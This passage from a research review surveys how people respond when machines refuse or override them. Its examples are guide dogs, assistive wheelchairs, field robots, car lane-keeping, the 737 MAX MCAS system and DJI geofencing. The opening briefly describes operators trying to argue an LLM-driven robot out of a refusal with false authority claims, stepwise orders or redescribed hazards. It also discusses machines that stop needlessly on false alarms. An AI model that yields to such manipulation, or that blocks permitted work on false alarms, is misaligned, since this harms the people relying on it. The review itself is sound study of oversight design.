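Most of the refusals in these studies were scripted, so everyone in a group heard or read much the same words. A robot run by a large language model, a program that generates text, can compose a new refusal for each order. Briggs and Wasylyshyn want researchers to test the refusals that such models produce and how those refusals affect trust. They cite a 2024 study by Wen, Ferraro and Matuszek, which compared GPT-4's decisions to reject orders, and its justifications, with those of people. That comparison can show whether a model refuses as a person would, but not how an operator responds to the refusal.

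The operator's reply matters more when the robot uses a language model, because the robot can respond to almost anything the operator says. The Nao on the table accepted one unverified promise. Operators could also try claiming authority, breaking the order into harmless-looking steps or describing the hazard differently, and they might remember whatever worked. Researchers would need to record several exchanges with each operator and note whether the operator accepted the refusal, asked for a reason, corrected a misunderstanding or made something up. They would also need to know what was in front of the robot, since "the way is clear" could be a correction or a lie.

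## What operators say in interviews

Most of the experiments on refusals and overrides lasted no more than a few hours, which is too short to show how people live with a partner that sometimes disobeys them. Guide-dog handlers live with such a partner for years, often with several dogs one after another. Researchers have interviewed these handlers, people who drove wheelchairs that stop or steer by themselves, and people who work with robots in search and rescue, farming and industry.

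### Guide-dog handlers

In *Towards Robotic Companions*, Hwang, Jung and colleagues (2024) interviewed 23 handlers and five professional trainers, and watched seven of the handlers walk with their dogs in familiar surroundings. The handlers had a median age of 69 and a median of 21 years' experience. Three researchers coded about five interviews each, and one of them coded the rest. The whole team then grouped the codes into themes and revised them until everyone agreed.

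One handler said of dogs, "They can't communicate why, but they just stop." Two handlers described searching for the hazard with a foot or a hand when a dog stops. If handlers find nothing, they may decide to go on, and this has led to accidents such as tripping off a kerb and falling into a pool.

One trainer told of a former client who died in a subway station after she heard a train, believed it was hers and told her dog to board. There was no train at her platform. The trainer didn't mention whether the dog resisted, so the story is evidence of how badly a handler can misjudge a situation, but not necessarily of what happens when a handler overrules a refusal.

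If a handler searches and finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the dog was wrong. Handlers can find a kerb with a foot, but not a branch at head height or an approaching car. Another trainer said that clients have trouble hearing hybrid and electric cars, and that a dog will stop for one that is very close. The handler may then feel and hear nothing even though the dog is right.

A dog may also stop because something has distracted it. Hwang and colleagues don't report how handlers tell such a stop from a justified one. Judging by the interviews, handlers rely on touch, hearing, and their knowledge of the dog and the place. A handler with a new dog on an unfamiliar street has much less information to judge by.

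Handlers may also overrule a dog because they know the place. One woman who grew up in New York said that subway stairs are often so close to the track that her dog considers it unsafe to walk past them. She sometimes has to "encourage her to go along, even if she thinks it's unsafe", although guide-dog schools teach handlers never to do this. She may well be right about the stairs, but the dog could also be reacting to something new, and a handler who regularly urges it on there might not notice.

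Some deviations come from habit and have nothing to do with safety. Two handlers said that while they were on their way somewhere else, their dogs had led them to a grocery store they often visited. Both handlers corrected the dogs with a firm "No". But a trainer said handlers often don't correct this behaviour, because "some days you want the dog to go there".

Several handlers said they had not trusted their dogs at first. One had worked with six dogs before, but after nine days with her current one she said, "I don't yet trust my life to this new dog." Others said their trust grew as the dog got them through situations they couldn't have managed alone, such as a crowded construction area.

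Accepting a dog's judgement may be harder for people who are used to being obeyed. Optometry Times quotes a handler who trained assistance dogs for 20 years before losing their sight and had been certain that a dog would follow any command. With a guide dog, the handler "had to relinquish control and trust the dog".

Handlers nevertheless seem to keep a strong sense of agency. One had been hit by a drunk driver while walking with her first dog, and said the accident was partly her own fault and not the dog's. Hwang and colleagues take this acceptance of responsibility as a sign of agency, and attribute it to handlers' clear expectations of what their dogs can do. If they are right, people who know their partner well may avoid the loss of agency that Collier and colleagues measured with a robot arm. But a handler may also take the blame out of affection for the dog, which would be little evidence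 that she feels in control.

### What handlers want from a robot guide

Most of the handlers wanted a guide that could tell them about their surroundings, such as roadworks ahead, the colour of a traffic light or whether the right bus had arrived. One handler warned against too much spoken information, because blind people rely on their hearing to get around. A robot that explains why it has stopped at a crossing could therefore drown out the traffic its user is listening to.

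Three handlers stressed that they would need to stay in charge of a robot. One wanted to be able to change its program on the spot, and said that "if you can't do that, it might not be as useful as a dog". Hwang and colleagues suggest that a robot should start with limited autonomy and gain more as its user comes to trust it, much as handlers gradually leave more to their dogs.

None of these handlers had used a guide robot, and they generally assumed that one would guide as well as a dog. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people with a positive attitude to technology may have been more enthusiastic about guide robots. They also warn that a robot could detect an obstacle that isn't there and stop in the middle of a street. Someone who imagines a reliable robot can't say how they would respond to repeated false alarms, and after a few weeks of false alarms they might want much more power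 to overrule the robot.

Other recent studies add little on refusals. In *See Spot Guide* (2024), a guide-dog handler tried Spot, a four-legged industrial robot. She found its handle comfortable and tested walking, turning and stairs. The paper's table comparing the robot with a guide dog lists intelligent disobedience only as "possible". *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* (2025) reports that 18 participants differed in how they wanted a robot to walk, navigate and communicate, and recommends letting users customise it. For *Human-Centered Development of Guide Dog Robots* (2025), researchers interviewed and observed four handlers and two trainers, and walked blindfolded with guide dogs.

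*Lessons Learned from Developing a Human-Centered Guide Dog Robot for Mobility Assistance* (2024) draws on interviews with 23 handlers, six other blind or low-vision people and six trainers. The handlers are probably the same 23 that Hwang and colleagues interviewed, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

### Wheelchairs that stop or steer away

Wheelchair users have commented on refusals and overrides just after experiencing them. *Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment* (Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues, 2016) studied ten people aged 62 to 98 with mild to moderate cognitive impairment, who lived in three Canadian care homes. Each drove a powered wheelchair in five sessions over about two weeks, while a researcher simulated the chair's "intelligent" behaviour with a second joystick.

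The chair had three modes. In the basic mode, it slowed within 60 centimetres of an obstacle and stopped within 30. In the steering correction mode, it usually turned away from the obstacle without stopping. In the automatic mode, it drove by itself, though the user could stop it by pulling back on the joystick. A voice announced most interventions with messages such as "Stopping" or "Turning away", and in the first two modes the joystick also vibrated.

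The residents talked about the chair as they drove, and the researchers interviewed them after each mode. Three researchers independently coded 40 per cent of the material and agreed on the rest through discussion. The researchers told everyone about the hidden operator before each session, but several residents still seemed to think the chair was acting on its own.

Being stopped did not always help people find another way. One man said the basic mode was "not really doing much to help", because he had to find free space by trial and error. In the hallway, he worried that he would drive into oncoming traffic while trying to get round a box. Another resident said "sometimes I would like to go my own way" when the voice directed him along a route he didn't want to take.

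Two residents tested the chair on purpose. The man who had trouble with the box drove at obstacles and even at passing staff, and afterwards seemed more confident in the steering correction. A woman said she had tried to run into something to make sure the chair worked. "I want confidence in the chair," she said. Drivers also tested the limits of Broad and colleagues' controller, but their reasons were unclear.

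People also tried to overrule the automatic mode, especially when it drove them up to a table. Some waved their hands, shouted "stop!" or reached out to tap the tabletop, even though the chair was moving slowly. The tabletop was close to their knees and hands, and they may not have trusted the chair to stop in time. One woman wanted to decide where the chair went, "even if it was the wrong thing", as long as it didn't hurt anyone.

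After each task, the residents ranked the modes. They ranked steering correction, in which the chair overrode the driver by steering, above the basic mode, in which it refused by stopping, in 28 of the 50 rankings and below it in nine. They also preferred steering correction to the automatic mode overall, but not in the hallway.

| Task | Preferred steering correction | Preferred automatic mode | No preference |
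|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in and out of a lift | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Parking under a table | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Backing into a parking place | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Driving along a hallway | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Obstacle course | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Steering correction's overall lead over both other modes was statistically significant, but no difference within a single task was. Ten people supplied all 50 rankings, so one or two with firm views could have influenced the total considerably. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that users will briefly give up control of direction if they keep control of speed.

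Residents' preferences also depended on how they felt and where they were. A man with Parkinson's disease would use the automatic mode when his symptoms made movement difficult, but otherwise wanted to drive himself. A woman would use it when she was tired or sore, and others wanted it in crowds or unfamiliar places. The most experienced driver said that the chair "made no difference" to his driving and that he wouldn't use it. A fixed rule for when the chair takes over would therefore suit some residents badly, and might suit a resident on some days but not others.

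Opinions about being told when the chair intervened varied just as much. The woman who had tried to crash the chair said of its jerky stops and starts, "I like that it lets me know that I am doing something wrong". But she grew tired of the voice and felt she didn't need an explanation. Three residents wanted more information about where obstacles were and which way to steer.

Another woman preferred the automatic mode after her first session but later preferred the modes that let her drive, apparently because she had become more confident. Viswanathan and colleagues point out that in earlier interview studies, including Kairy, Rushton and colleagues' *Exploring Powered Wheelchair Users and Their Caregivers' Perspectives* (2014), people judged chairs they had only heard described or seen on video. Their preferences, and those of guide-dog handlers asked about a robot, might also have changed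 once they had used the machines.

### When driving data and opinions differ

Trials that record both people's driving and their opinions show that the two don't always match. In *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013), two older adults drove a wheelchair through an obstacle course with and without a system that stopped the chair before a collision. If the chair stayed blocked for about two seconds, a voice suggested a direction, such as "try turning left", and repeated the suggestion every five seconds. With the system, they had fewer collisions and rated the driving less demanding, but they didn't finish any sooner.

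How and colleagues also summarise earlier trials. In one, disabled people preferred a chair that steered around obstacles to one without assistance, although they took longer to finish the course with it and still had some collisions. In another, 18 mostly older adults drove a household course with shared control and with a mode that only prevented collisions. Everyone finished with shared control, but some people could not finish with collision prevention alone. Shared control was also generally more efficient, except for people with high cognitive ability. How and colleagues think these people may have fought it.

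Viswanathan and colleagues describe a trial in which Carlson and Demiris tested a wheelchair that guided its driver back towards a planned path. The one wheelchair user who took part drove more safely and smoothly, and reacted faster in a second task. She liked the help but felt that the chair sometimes "overcompensated" by making a larger detour than necessary. Safety measurements alone would not have revealed this complaint, which might matter to someone who uses the chair every day.

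### Experienced members of human-robot teams

People who work with robots also have to judge unexpected actions, sometimes from a control room. Senaratne, Tian and colleagues interviewed 16 people for *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (2025). The interviewees had an average of 3.3 years' experience with their robots, and their work included searching simulated disaster sites, picking apples, mapping mines with drones and making aircraft parts. Fourteen worked in robotics research or engineering, one was a trainee surgeon and one was an artist.

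One researcher coded the transcripts, starting with codes based on the interview questions and adding others as new topics came up. Colleagues checked the codes at weekly meetings. The interviewers had explained situational awareness, which means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next, before asking about failures caused by gaps in it. Participants may therefore have blamed poor awareness for some failures that had other causes, such as awkward controls.

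Several participants described mistaking normal behaviour for a fault. One worked with a factory robot that stood still while it planned its next movement. This person thought it was broken and did something its program did not allow for, which disrupted the process. Four participants mentioned a robot that was slowly climbing a rocky slope. An operator took over and forced it upwards, and it rolled over and broke the drone on its back. All four had worked on the same kind of mission, so they may have been recalling a single accident.

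An operator's own command can also cause behaviour that looks like a deviation. One participant couldn't understand why a drone had flown backwards until after the flight, when a scan of the site showed the layout. The operator had chosen the wrong type of destination marker. In another case, a robot arm took an odd path because its program had calculated eight possible routes and picked one at random, so a truthful explanation could not have given the operator any particular reason for the choice.

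Operators also intervened because they thought they knew better. Two people who worked with apple-picking robots said they sometimes stopped the robot and later realised that it could have continued. One estimated that this happened about 30 per cent of the time. In search and rescue, people sometimes had to "fight for control" with a robot that could switch between manual and autonomous driving by itself, as in the experiment by Chiou and colleagues. The operator had to notice each switch and decide whether the robot was right to make it.

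Nine of the 16 participants wanted to be able to ask a robot for an explanation. One would ask an apple-picking robot "why did you stop?" to find out whether there had been too much force on a joint. Another wanted to know how certain the robot was that it could finish a task, to help decide whether to take over. Participants also wanted explanations after a failed mission, when they would have time to study why the robot had taken a particular route.

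How much operators need to know during a mission depends on the situation. Participants said they needed to pay closer attention in difficult terrain, when people or robots were in danger, and at the start of a mission. Eleven already used sound alerts, for example when a robot failed at a task or was waiting for instructions. But some warned that operators start to ignore alerts if there are too many, and that long explanations take up time in an emergency.

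### How people infer the reason

All three groups looked for a reason they could confirm themselves. Handlers searched by touch, wheelchair drivers looked around and listened to the chair's announcements, and remote operators watched the robot's movements on a screen. When people couldn't find a reason, they sometimes assumed there wasn't one. The handlers who went on after an unsuccessful search and the operator who forced the robot up the slope may have made this mistake.

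Announcing a stop only partly solves this problem. A wheelchair driver who hears "Stopping" still has to work out why the chair stopped, just as the drivers in Koo and colleagues' experiment did when they heard only that the car was braking.

### What makes people accept a deviation

Guide-dog handlers mostly said they accepted a dog's judgement because it had proved reliable over time. However, Hwang and colleagues recruited participants through guide-dog organisations, training schools and personal recommendations, so people who gave up their dogs because they never learned to trust them were less likely to take part. The interviews can show how trust develops in partnerships that last, but not how often it fails to develop.

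The wheelchair drivers had less experience with their chair but often a stronger reason to put up with its interventions. Five of the ten had already been refused the use of a powered wheelchair and would probably have had to do without one otherwise. This may explain why a resident who considered herself a bad driver welcomed the interventions, while the most experienced driver saw no use for them.

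For people in human-robot teams, understanding how the robot works seemed to matter more. Most of them were engineers or researchers, who can understand an explanation about joint forces or path planning. A farm worker might need the same information as advice about what to do next. The count of nine participants who wanted explanations is only a rough guide, because interviewers did not ask everyone the same follow-up questions.

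### Workarounds over months

Guide-dog handlers described the most detailed long-term workarounds. Dogs learn at school to stop at kerbs and hazards, but handlers then adjust what their dogs stop for. One taught her dog to stop only for obstacles at least two inches (5 centimetres) high, while another, who lived where pavements were badly broken, taught hers to stop at cracks. A handler with some remaining sight avoided one regular stop by giving the command to turn left just before the kerb. She said this was quicker, though she probably shouldn't do it.

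This training takes time, and handlers have to start again with each new dog. A replacement robot could keep the user's settings from the old one, but it could also keep unsafe behavior, such as not stopping at a place that has since become dangerous.

There is much less evidence about long-term workarounds with wheelchairs. The residents in Viswanathan and colleagues' study drove for only about two weeks. In an older trial that How and colleagues summarise, six people with mild dementia had 12 hours of training on a chair with a padded skirt that stopped it on contact. Only those who were suitable after the training kept using it. One became more mobile, but another disliked how slow, bulky and hard to use it was. In a trial with four children, trainers gradually reduced the chair's help over eight weeks as the children drove better and needed it to intervene less.

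Members of human-robot teams reported changing both their own habits and the robot's settings. Two said that people often overrode the robot unnecessarily when they first used it. Others slowed a robot down when they needed more time to judge whether to stop it; the artist once ran one at a quarter of its normal speed. One drone's operators had to turn off collision avoidance because dust kept the drone from moving, and it then hit a real object they hadn't noticed. The handler who taught her dog to ignore low obstacles had found a safer compromise, because the dog would still stop for higher ones.

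## Evidence from cars, aircraft and drones in use

Drivers, airline pilots and drone operators have spent years using machines that act against their input. They face real stakes, and many can switch the function off, which few laboratory participants could do. But they were not randomly assigned to different machines, so it is harder to tell why they behave as they do.

### How cars steer and slow down against the driver

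A lane-keeping system uses a camera to detect the lane markings. If the car drifts towards a line and the driver hasn't indicated, the system steers slightly or brakes the wheels on one side to bring the car back. *University of Melbourne's Driver assist technology saves lives* says this feels like the wheel tugging or nudging against the driver's hands.

A speed-assistance system finds the speed limit by reading road signs with a camera, checking a map, or both. When the driver exceeds the limit, it may sound a warning, make the accelerator harder to press or hold back acceleration, depending on the car. The driver still makes the final decision, as Rzeczpospolita's *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (2026) points out. Only systems that resist the pedal or hold back acceleration act against the driver.

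Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include both functions, and speed assistance turns back on each time the driver starts the car. In the United States, many cars remember the driver's last setting, so researchers can check parked cars to find out how many drivers have switched a function off.

### How many drivers leave the systems on

*Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. In 2023, observers checked the settings of 2,384 cars that owners had brought to dealers near Washington, DC, for servicing. Lane warnings, lane steering or both were on in 87 per cent of them. The table gives separate figures for lane steering, counting only cars that had it.

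| Make | Main lane warning | Warning or steering on | Steering on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Vibration | 78% | 35% |
| Honda | Vibration, then sound | 75% | 56% |
| Hyundai | Sound | 63% | 58% |
| Kia | Sound | 56% | 46% |
| Mazda | Vibration or sound, as the driver chooses | 99% | 97% |
| Volvo | Vibration | 93% | 89% |

The overall figure is high partly because Mazdas and Volvos made up 60 per cent of the sample. If each make counted equally, the average would be 77 per cent. The overall figure also includes drivers who kept the warnings but turned off the steering. This was the most common choice among Ford drivers, at 42 per cent. They apparently wanted to be warned when they were leaving the lane but didn't want the car to steer them back.

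The two makes that warn mainly by sound had the lowest rates, which fits earlier surveys in which drivers found audible lane alerts annoying. But the makes also differ in how well and how early their systems steer, so the type of warning may not be the reason.

Drivers were also more likely to leave the system on if turning it off took more effort. It was on in 93 per cent of cars with the control in a settings menu and 81 per cent of those with a button. After allowing for make and other differences, Cox and colleagues estimate that a menu made the system 15 per cent more likely to be on. Some drivers may therefore tolerate a system that they would turn off if it took one press.

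For speed warnings, the type of alert seemed to make an even larger difference. Visual warnings were on in 70 per cent of the cars that had them, but audible ones in only 14 per cent. Many drivers with the sound off may never have changed the factory setting, rather than having tried the sound and rejected it. At least one Mazda model left the factory with the warnings off, and only 2 per cent of Mazdas had the sound on, compared with 16 of the 19 Hyundais and Kias.

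A similar study in 2016 found lane systems switched on in only 51 per cent of cars. In IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), the institute's president attributes the increase to growing awareness and manufacturers' efforts. The mix of makes changed between the studies, but use also rose among Ford, Honda and Volvo drivers, so the increase is probably real. The figures can't show how much of it came from better steering, less irritating warnings or controls that are harder to reach.

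### Why drivers switch them off

Surveys can cover the European systems that switch back on each time the vehicle starts, but their results vary widely. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025), commissioned by the international motoring federation FIA, drew on 13,374 responses, five-sixths of them from Germany and Austria. The British consumer organisation Which? surveyed 1,561 car owners in January 2025. Volny.centrum.cz's *Za asistenty se v autech připlácejí desetitisíce, řidiči je přesto vypínají* reports a 2026 survey for a British dealer group, and auto motor und sport's *Wenig Informationen, wenig Vertrauen* reports a survey of German lorry drivers.

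| Source | People or cars | What counts as switching off | Lane keeping off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | 2,384 US cars | Warning and steering both off when checked | 13% |
| Volny.centrum.cz | 1,350 UK drivers | Avoiding the function | Almost 18% |
| MdynamiX | 13,374 responses, mostly German and Austrian | Actively switching it off | 31% |
| Which? | 1,561 UK car owners | Switching it off at least some of the time | 42% |
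| auto motor und sport | 507 German lorry drivers | Regularly not using it | 56% |

Someone who turns lane keeping off only on narrow roads would count in the Which? survey but might not in the others. The lorry drivers' behaviour is harder to explain this way, because only 5 per cent of them regularly turned off emergency braking. They seem to object to lane keeping in particular, perhaps because it intervenes far more often.

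In the MdynamiX survey, 54 per cent of the people who gave reasons for turning off lane keeping cited unpleasant interventions, 33 per cent unreliability and 28 per cent unpleasant warnings. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, had a much lower switch-off rate of 13 per cent, but drivers choose when to start it, so it rarely acts against what they are doing. Even so, 23 per cent of those who gave reasons for turning it off mentioned a loss of control. Ecomento's *ADAS-Studie* (2025) reports a German survey by the research firm UScale in which 31 per cent of people who used adaptive cruise control felt patronised by it.

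Sounds matter more for speed assistance. A little over a quarter of the 4,553 German drivers in a UScale survey turned it off, and 79 per cent of those who did blamed the repeated warning sounds, according to Dagens PS's *För mycket "pling och plong" i nya bilar*.

Some of these drivers have good reason to be annoyed. *Speed limit warning fail* (Hyde, 2026) reports Thatcham Research tests in which one model displayed the wrong limit a quarter of the time. A 75-year-old driver told Which? that her Hyundai resisted her steering when she crossed the centre line to pass parked cars. The car had registered her command correctly but misidentified the reason for it. Hyundai replied that drivers may need time to get used to the technology and can adjust it or turn it off.

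Other drivers adapt without switching anything off. A Which? motoring writer who had driven 11 cars in three months said he soon learned each one's quirks and where he needed to pay extra attention. Drivers can also indicate before crossing a line to signal to the car that the crossing is deliberate. The surveys don't show how many have learned to do this.

Informing drivers might help, but the evidence is mixed. People who felt very familiar with lane keeping rated their satisfaction with it 3.49 out of 5, compared with 1.80 for people who didn't know it well, though drivers who like a system probably also take more trouble to learn about it. Dealers had instructed 48 per cent of respondents in Austria and 31 per cent in Germany, yet Austrians trusted lane keeping less. When MdynamiX asked what needed improving, 45 per cent chose precision and 30 per cent chose being able to follow what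 the system was doing.

When drivers switch a system off, they can also make it look less effective than it is. An IIHS report found that cars with lane departure warning had 11 per cent fewer crashes of the kinds the warning is meant to prevent, and suggested that the figure was low because many drivers had turned the warning off. If only half had it on, their crashes would have to fall by about 22 per cent to produce that average. This assumes that the two halves drove equally well, but cautious drivers may be more likely to keep warnings on.

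### How MCAS moved the stabilizer

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after an automatic function repeatedly pushed their noses down while the pilots tried to raise them. Boeing had added the function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because the aircraft's large engines changed how it handled when the nose was high. Pilots normally have to pull harder on the control column as the nose rises, and MCAS was meant to preserve that feel.

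It worked by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail:

1. A vane on the side of the aircraft measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS used only one of the two vanes.
2. If the measured angle was too high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS turned the stabilizer to push the nose down. It moved 0.27 degrees per second for up to about 9 seconds, or 2.5 degrees in all.
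3. The pilots could interrupt this with the electric trim switches on the control column, which turn the stabilizer back.
4. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again if the measured angle was still too high.

Suppose the vane is stuck at a high reading and the pilots undo 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees each time. The stabilizer then ends each cycle 1 degree further nose-down, and after three cycles it is off by 3 degrees. Each of the pilots' inputs moves the stabilizer back, but not far enough, so they gradually lose control.

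Pulling the column back didn't stop MCAS either. On earlier 737s, pulling against a runaway stabilizer cut off the electric trim, but Boeing had disabled this protection while MCAS was active. The reliable way to stop it was to flip two cutout switches between the pilots' seats. This also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim, so they had to turn the stabilizer with a hand wheel.

### What Boeing told pilots and expected of them

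Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' operating instructions and training, with the approval of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about how widely MCAS could operate. Boeing argued that pilots didn't need to know about MCAS because an existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer covered the fault, whatever its cause.

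That argument depends on pilots recognising the fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabilizer movement, counter it with the column, trim the aircraft again at once and follow the memorised procedure if necessary. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the faulty vane that could cause it. In a real flight, that fault also shook the captain's control column to warn of a stall and triggered alerts about speed and altitude.

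Boeing had some evidence that pilots might be slow to react. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by staff of the US House transportation committee, describes an early simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's assessment assumed that pilots would respond within 4 seconds.

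### What the crews did

Official investigations cover three flights with a faulty reading from a vane. The first two were on the same Lion Air aircraft.

| Flight | What the pilots knew | What they did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Nothing about MCAS | Used the cutout switches and turned the wheel by hand | Landed at the planned destination |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Nothing about MCAS or how the previous crew had stopped it | Countered it more than 20 times with the trim switches, but never used the cutout | Crashed, killing 189 people |
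| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Boeing's bulletin described the symptoms and the cutout | Used the cutout but couldn't turn the wheel by hand, then restored the electric trim | Crashed, killing 157 people |

On the first flight, a third pilot was in the cockpit, which may have helped. The crew's maintenance entry left out the column shaking and the cutout, so the next crew got no warning from their colleagues either. The next captain kept the aircraft under control for several minutes by trimming the nose back up, then handed over to the first officer, whose trim inputs were shorter. The Indonesian investigators concluded in their 2019 report that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had followed industry guidelines but were wrong, and that the lack of information about MCAS had made it harder for the crew to respond.

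The Ethiopian crew had more information because, after the first crash, Boeing and the FAA had issued documents that described the problem and told pilots to use the cutout switches, though neither document named MCAS. The crew flipped the switches within about a minute of the first MCAS movement. But the stabilizer was already well out of position, and the engines were still at take-off power. At the resulting speed, the force of the air on the tail made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. About two and a half minutes later, the crew restored the electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

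The Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures, including managing their speed. Either way, knowing from the bulletin which switches to use was not enough. The pilots also had to recognise the problem quickly, amid several alarms, and reduce the power.

These crashes show that Boeing's assumption was unsafe, since it was supposed to hold for ordinary crews and two crews didn't behave as expected. They can't show how much notice would have helped, because although one crew survived without it and another crashed with it, the flights also differed in their crews, speeds and altitudes. The faulty vane makes the effect of notice even harder to judge, because MCAS would seldom have activated if the readings had been correct, and its secrecy might then have caused no accident.

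Before the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both vanes, act only once each time the measured angle rises too high, and never move the stabilizer further than pilots can counter with the column. The FAA also required simulator training. These changes addressed the faulty sensor, the repeated overrides and the lack of notice together, so a safe record since then can't show which change mattered most.

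### Drones that refused to fly

The Chinese drone maker DJI introduced geofencing in 2013 to keep its customers' drones out of places such as airports and prisons. The drone compared its GPS position with a map of restricted areas, warned the user through an app and refused to enter them (Fortune, 2015).

*DJI releases public beta of GEO* (Schroth, 2016) describes a newer version of DJI's drone geofencing system that let operators override restrictions in certain situations. For the strictest zones, operators had to apply to DJI, wait for someone to review the request and obtain an unlocking licence. Fire and police departments could use a template letter, *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, stating that certified pilots would conduct their flights. An operator who got instant permission from the FAA's automated system might still have to wait for DJI.

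On 13 January 2025, DJI turned its no-fly zones in the United States into "enhanced warning zones" (DJI, 2025). Its drones no longer refuse to enter these zones. Instead, the app displays official FAA data and a warning that the operator can dismiss.

DJI gave several reasons. Regulators hold the operator responsible and had never required geofencing, and waiting for a licence could delay rescue work. The company's old map also followed international airport standards that didn't always match FAA data, which confused operators about where they could fly. DJI denied any political motive and said that geofencing had always been a tool for education, not enforcement. The claim about education is hard to reconcile with a system that kept a drone out of a zone until its operator had a licence.

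Critics doubted that warnings would be enough. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) questioned whether some pilots could be relied on to follow the rules, citing an unauthorised DJI drone that had just hit a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles. The collision happened on 9 January, four days before the change, so if anything it shows that the old system didn't keep every drone away from danger.

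Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reports that DJI's policy chief replied to critics that authorities now have Remote ID, a signal that identifies a drone in flight, to enforce the rules. The pilots' association AOPA was more cautious, writing that Remote ID lets authorities investigate violations "theoretically, at least". Remote ID also can't physically stop a drone from entering a flight path.

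Nobody appears to have published counts of incursions by DJI drones from before and after the US change. The FAA collects reports of drone sightings, but witnesses can rarely identify the manufacturer and sometimes mistake other objects for drones. DJI says there was "no evidence of increased risk" after it made a similar change in Europe, but it doesn't say what data it examined.

The European change could provide a better test, because DJI introduced it in stages. The first countries, including the UK, Belgium, Germany and France, got it in January 2024. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the remaining EU countries in January 2025. Countries that still had the blocks in early 2024 could serve as a control group for the first countries. The comparison would be rough, because DJI started with countries whose official maps met technical standards, and those countries may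 also have enforced their rules better.

### Robots that choose among many actions

Each of these machines deviates in only one or two ways. Lane keeping always moves the car back into its lane, so a driver who gets ten corrections a week soon knows what to expect. If a household robot also deviated ten times a week but in twenty different ways, its user would see each kind only about once every two weeks. Drivers' switch-off rates are therefore a poor guide to how many people would switch off such a robot, particularly if they depend on it, as some wheelchair users do.

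Switching off one function is also easier in a car, which drives normally without lane keeping. A robot that uses one program to choose all its actions may have no separate function to switch off. The 737 MAX had a milder version of this problem, since the switches that stopped MCAS also took away the pilots' electric trim. The switches prevented further deviations but didn't undo the previous ones. Similarly, an operator who shut down a robot arm halfway through moving a pan of hot oil would still have to make the pan safe.

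DJI could show operators in advance where the drone would refuse to fly because the zones were mapped, but no such map is possible for a robot that assesses hazards as it encounters them.

The lessons from MCAS about sensors and recognition apply better to robots. A faulty sensor can trigger the wrong action no matter how many actions a robot can take. A deviation is probably harder to recognize when the robot has more possible actions, because the operator can't rely on one familiar symptom. Airline pilots train for emergencies, yet two crews failed to recover when MCAS kept repeating a single movement. A designer who expects untrained users to identify an unfamiliar deviation within seconds would need to test that with the alarms sounding.
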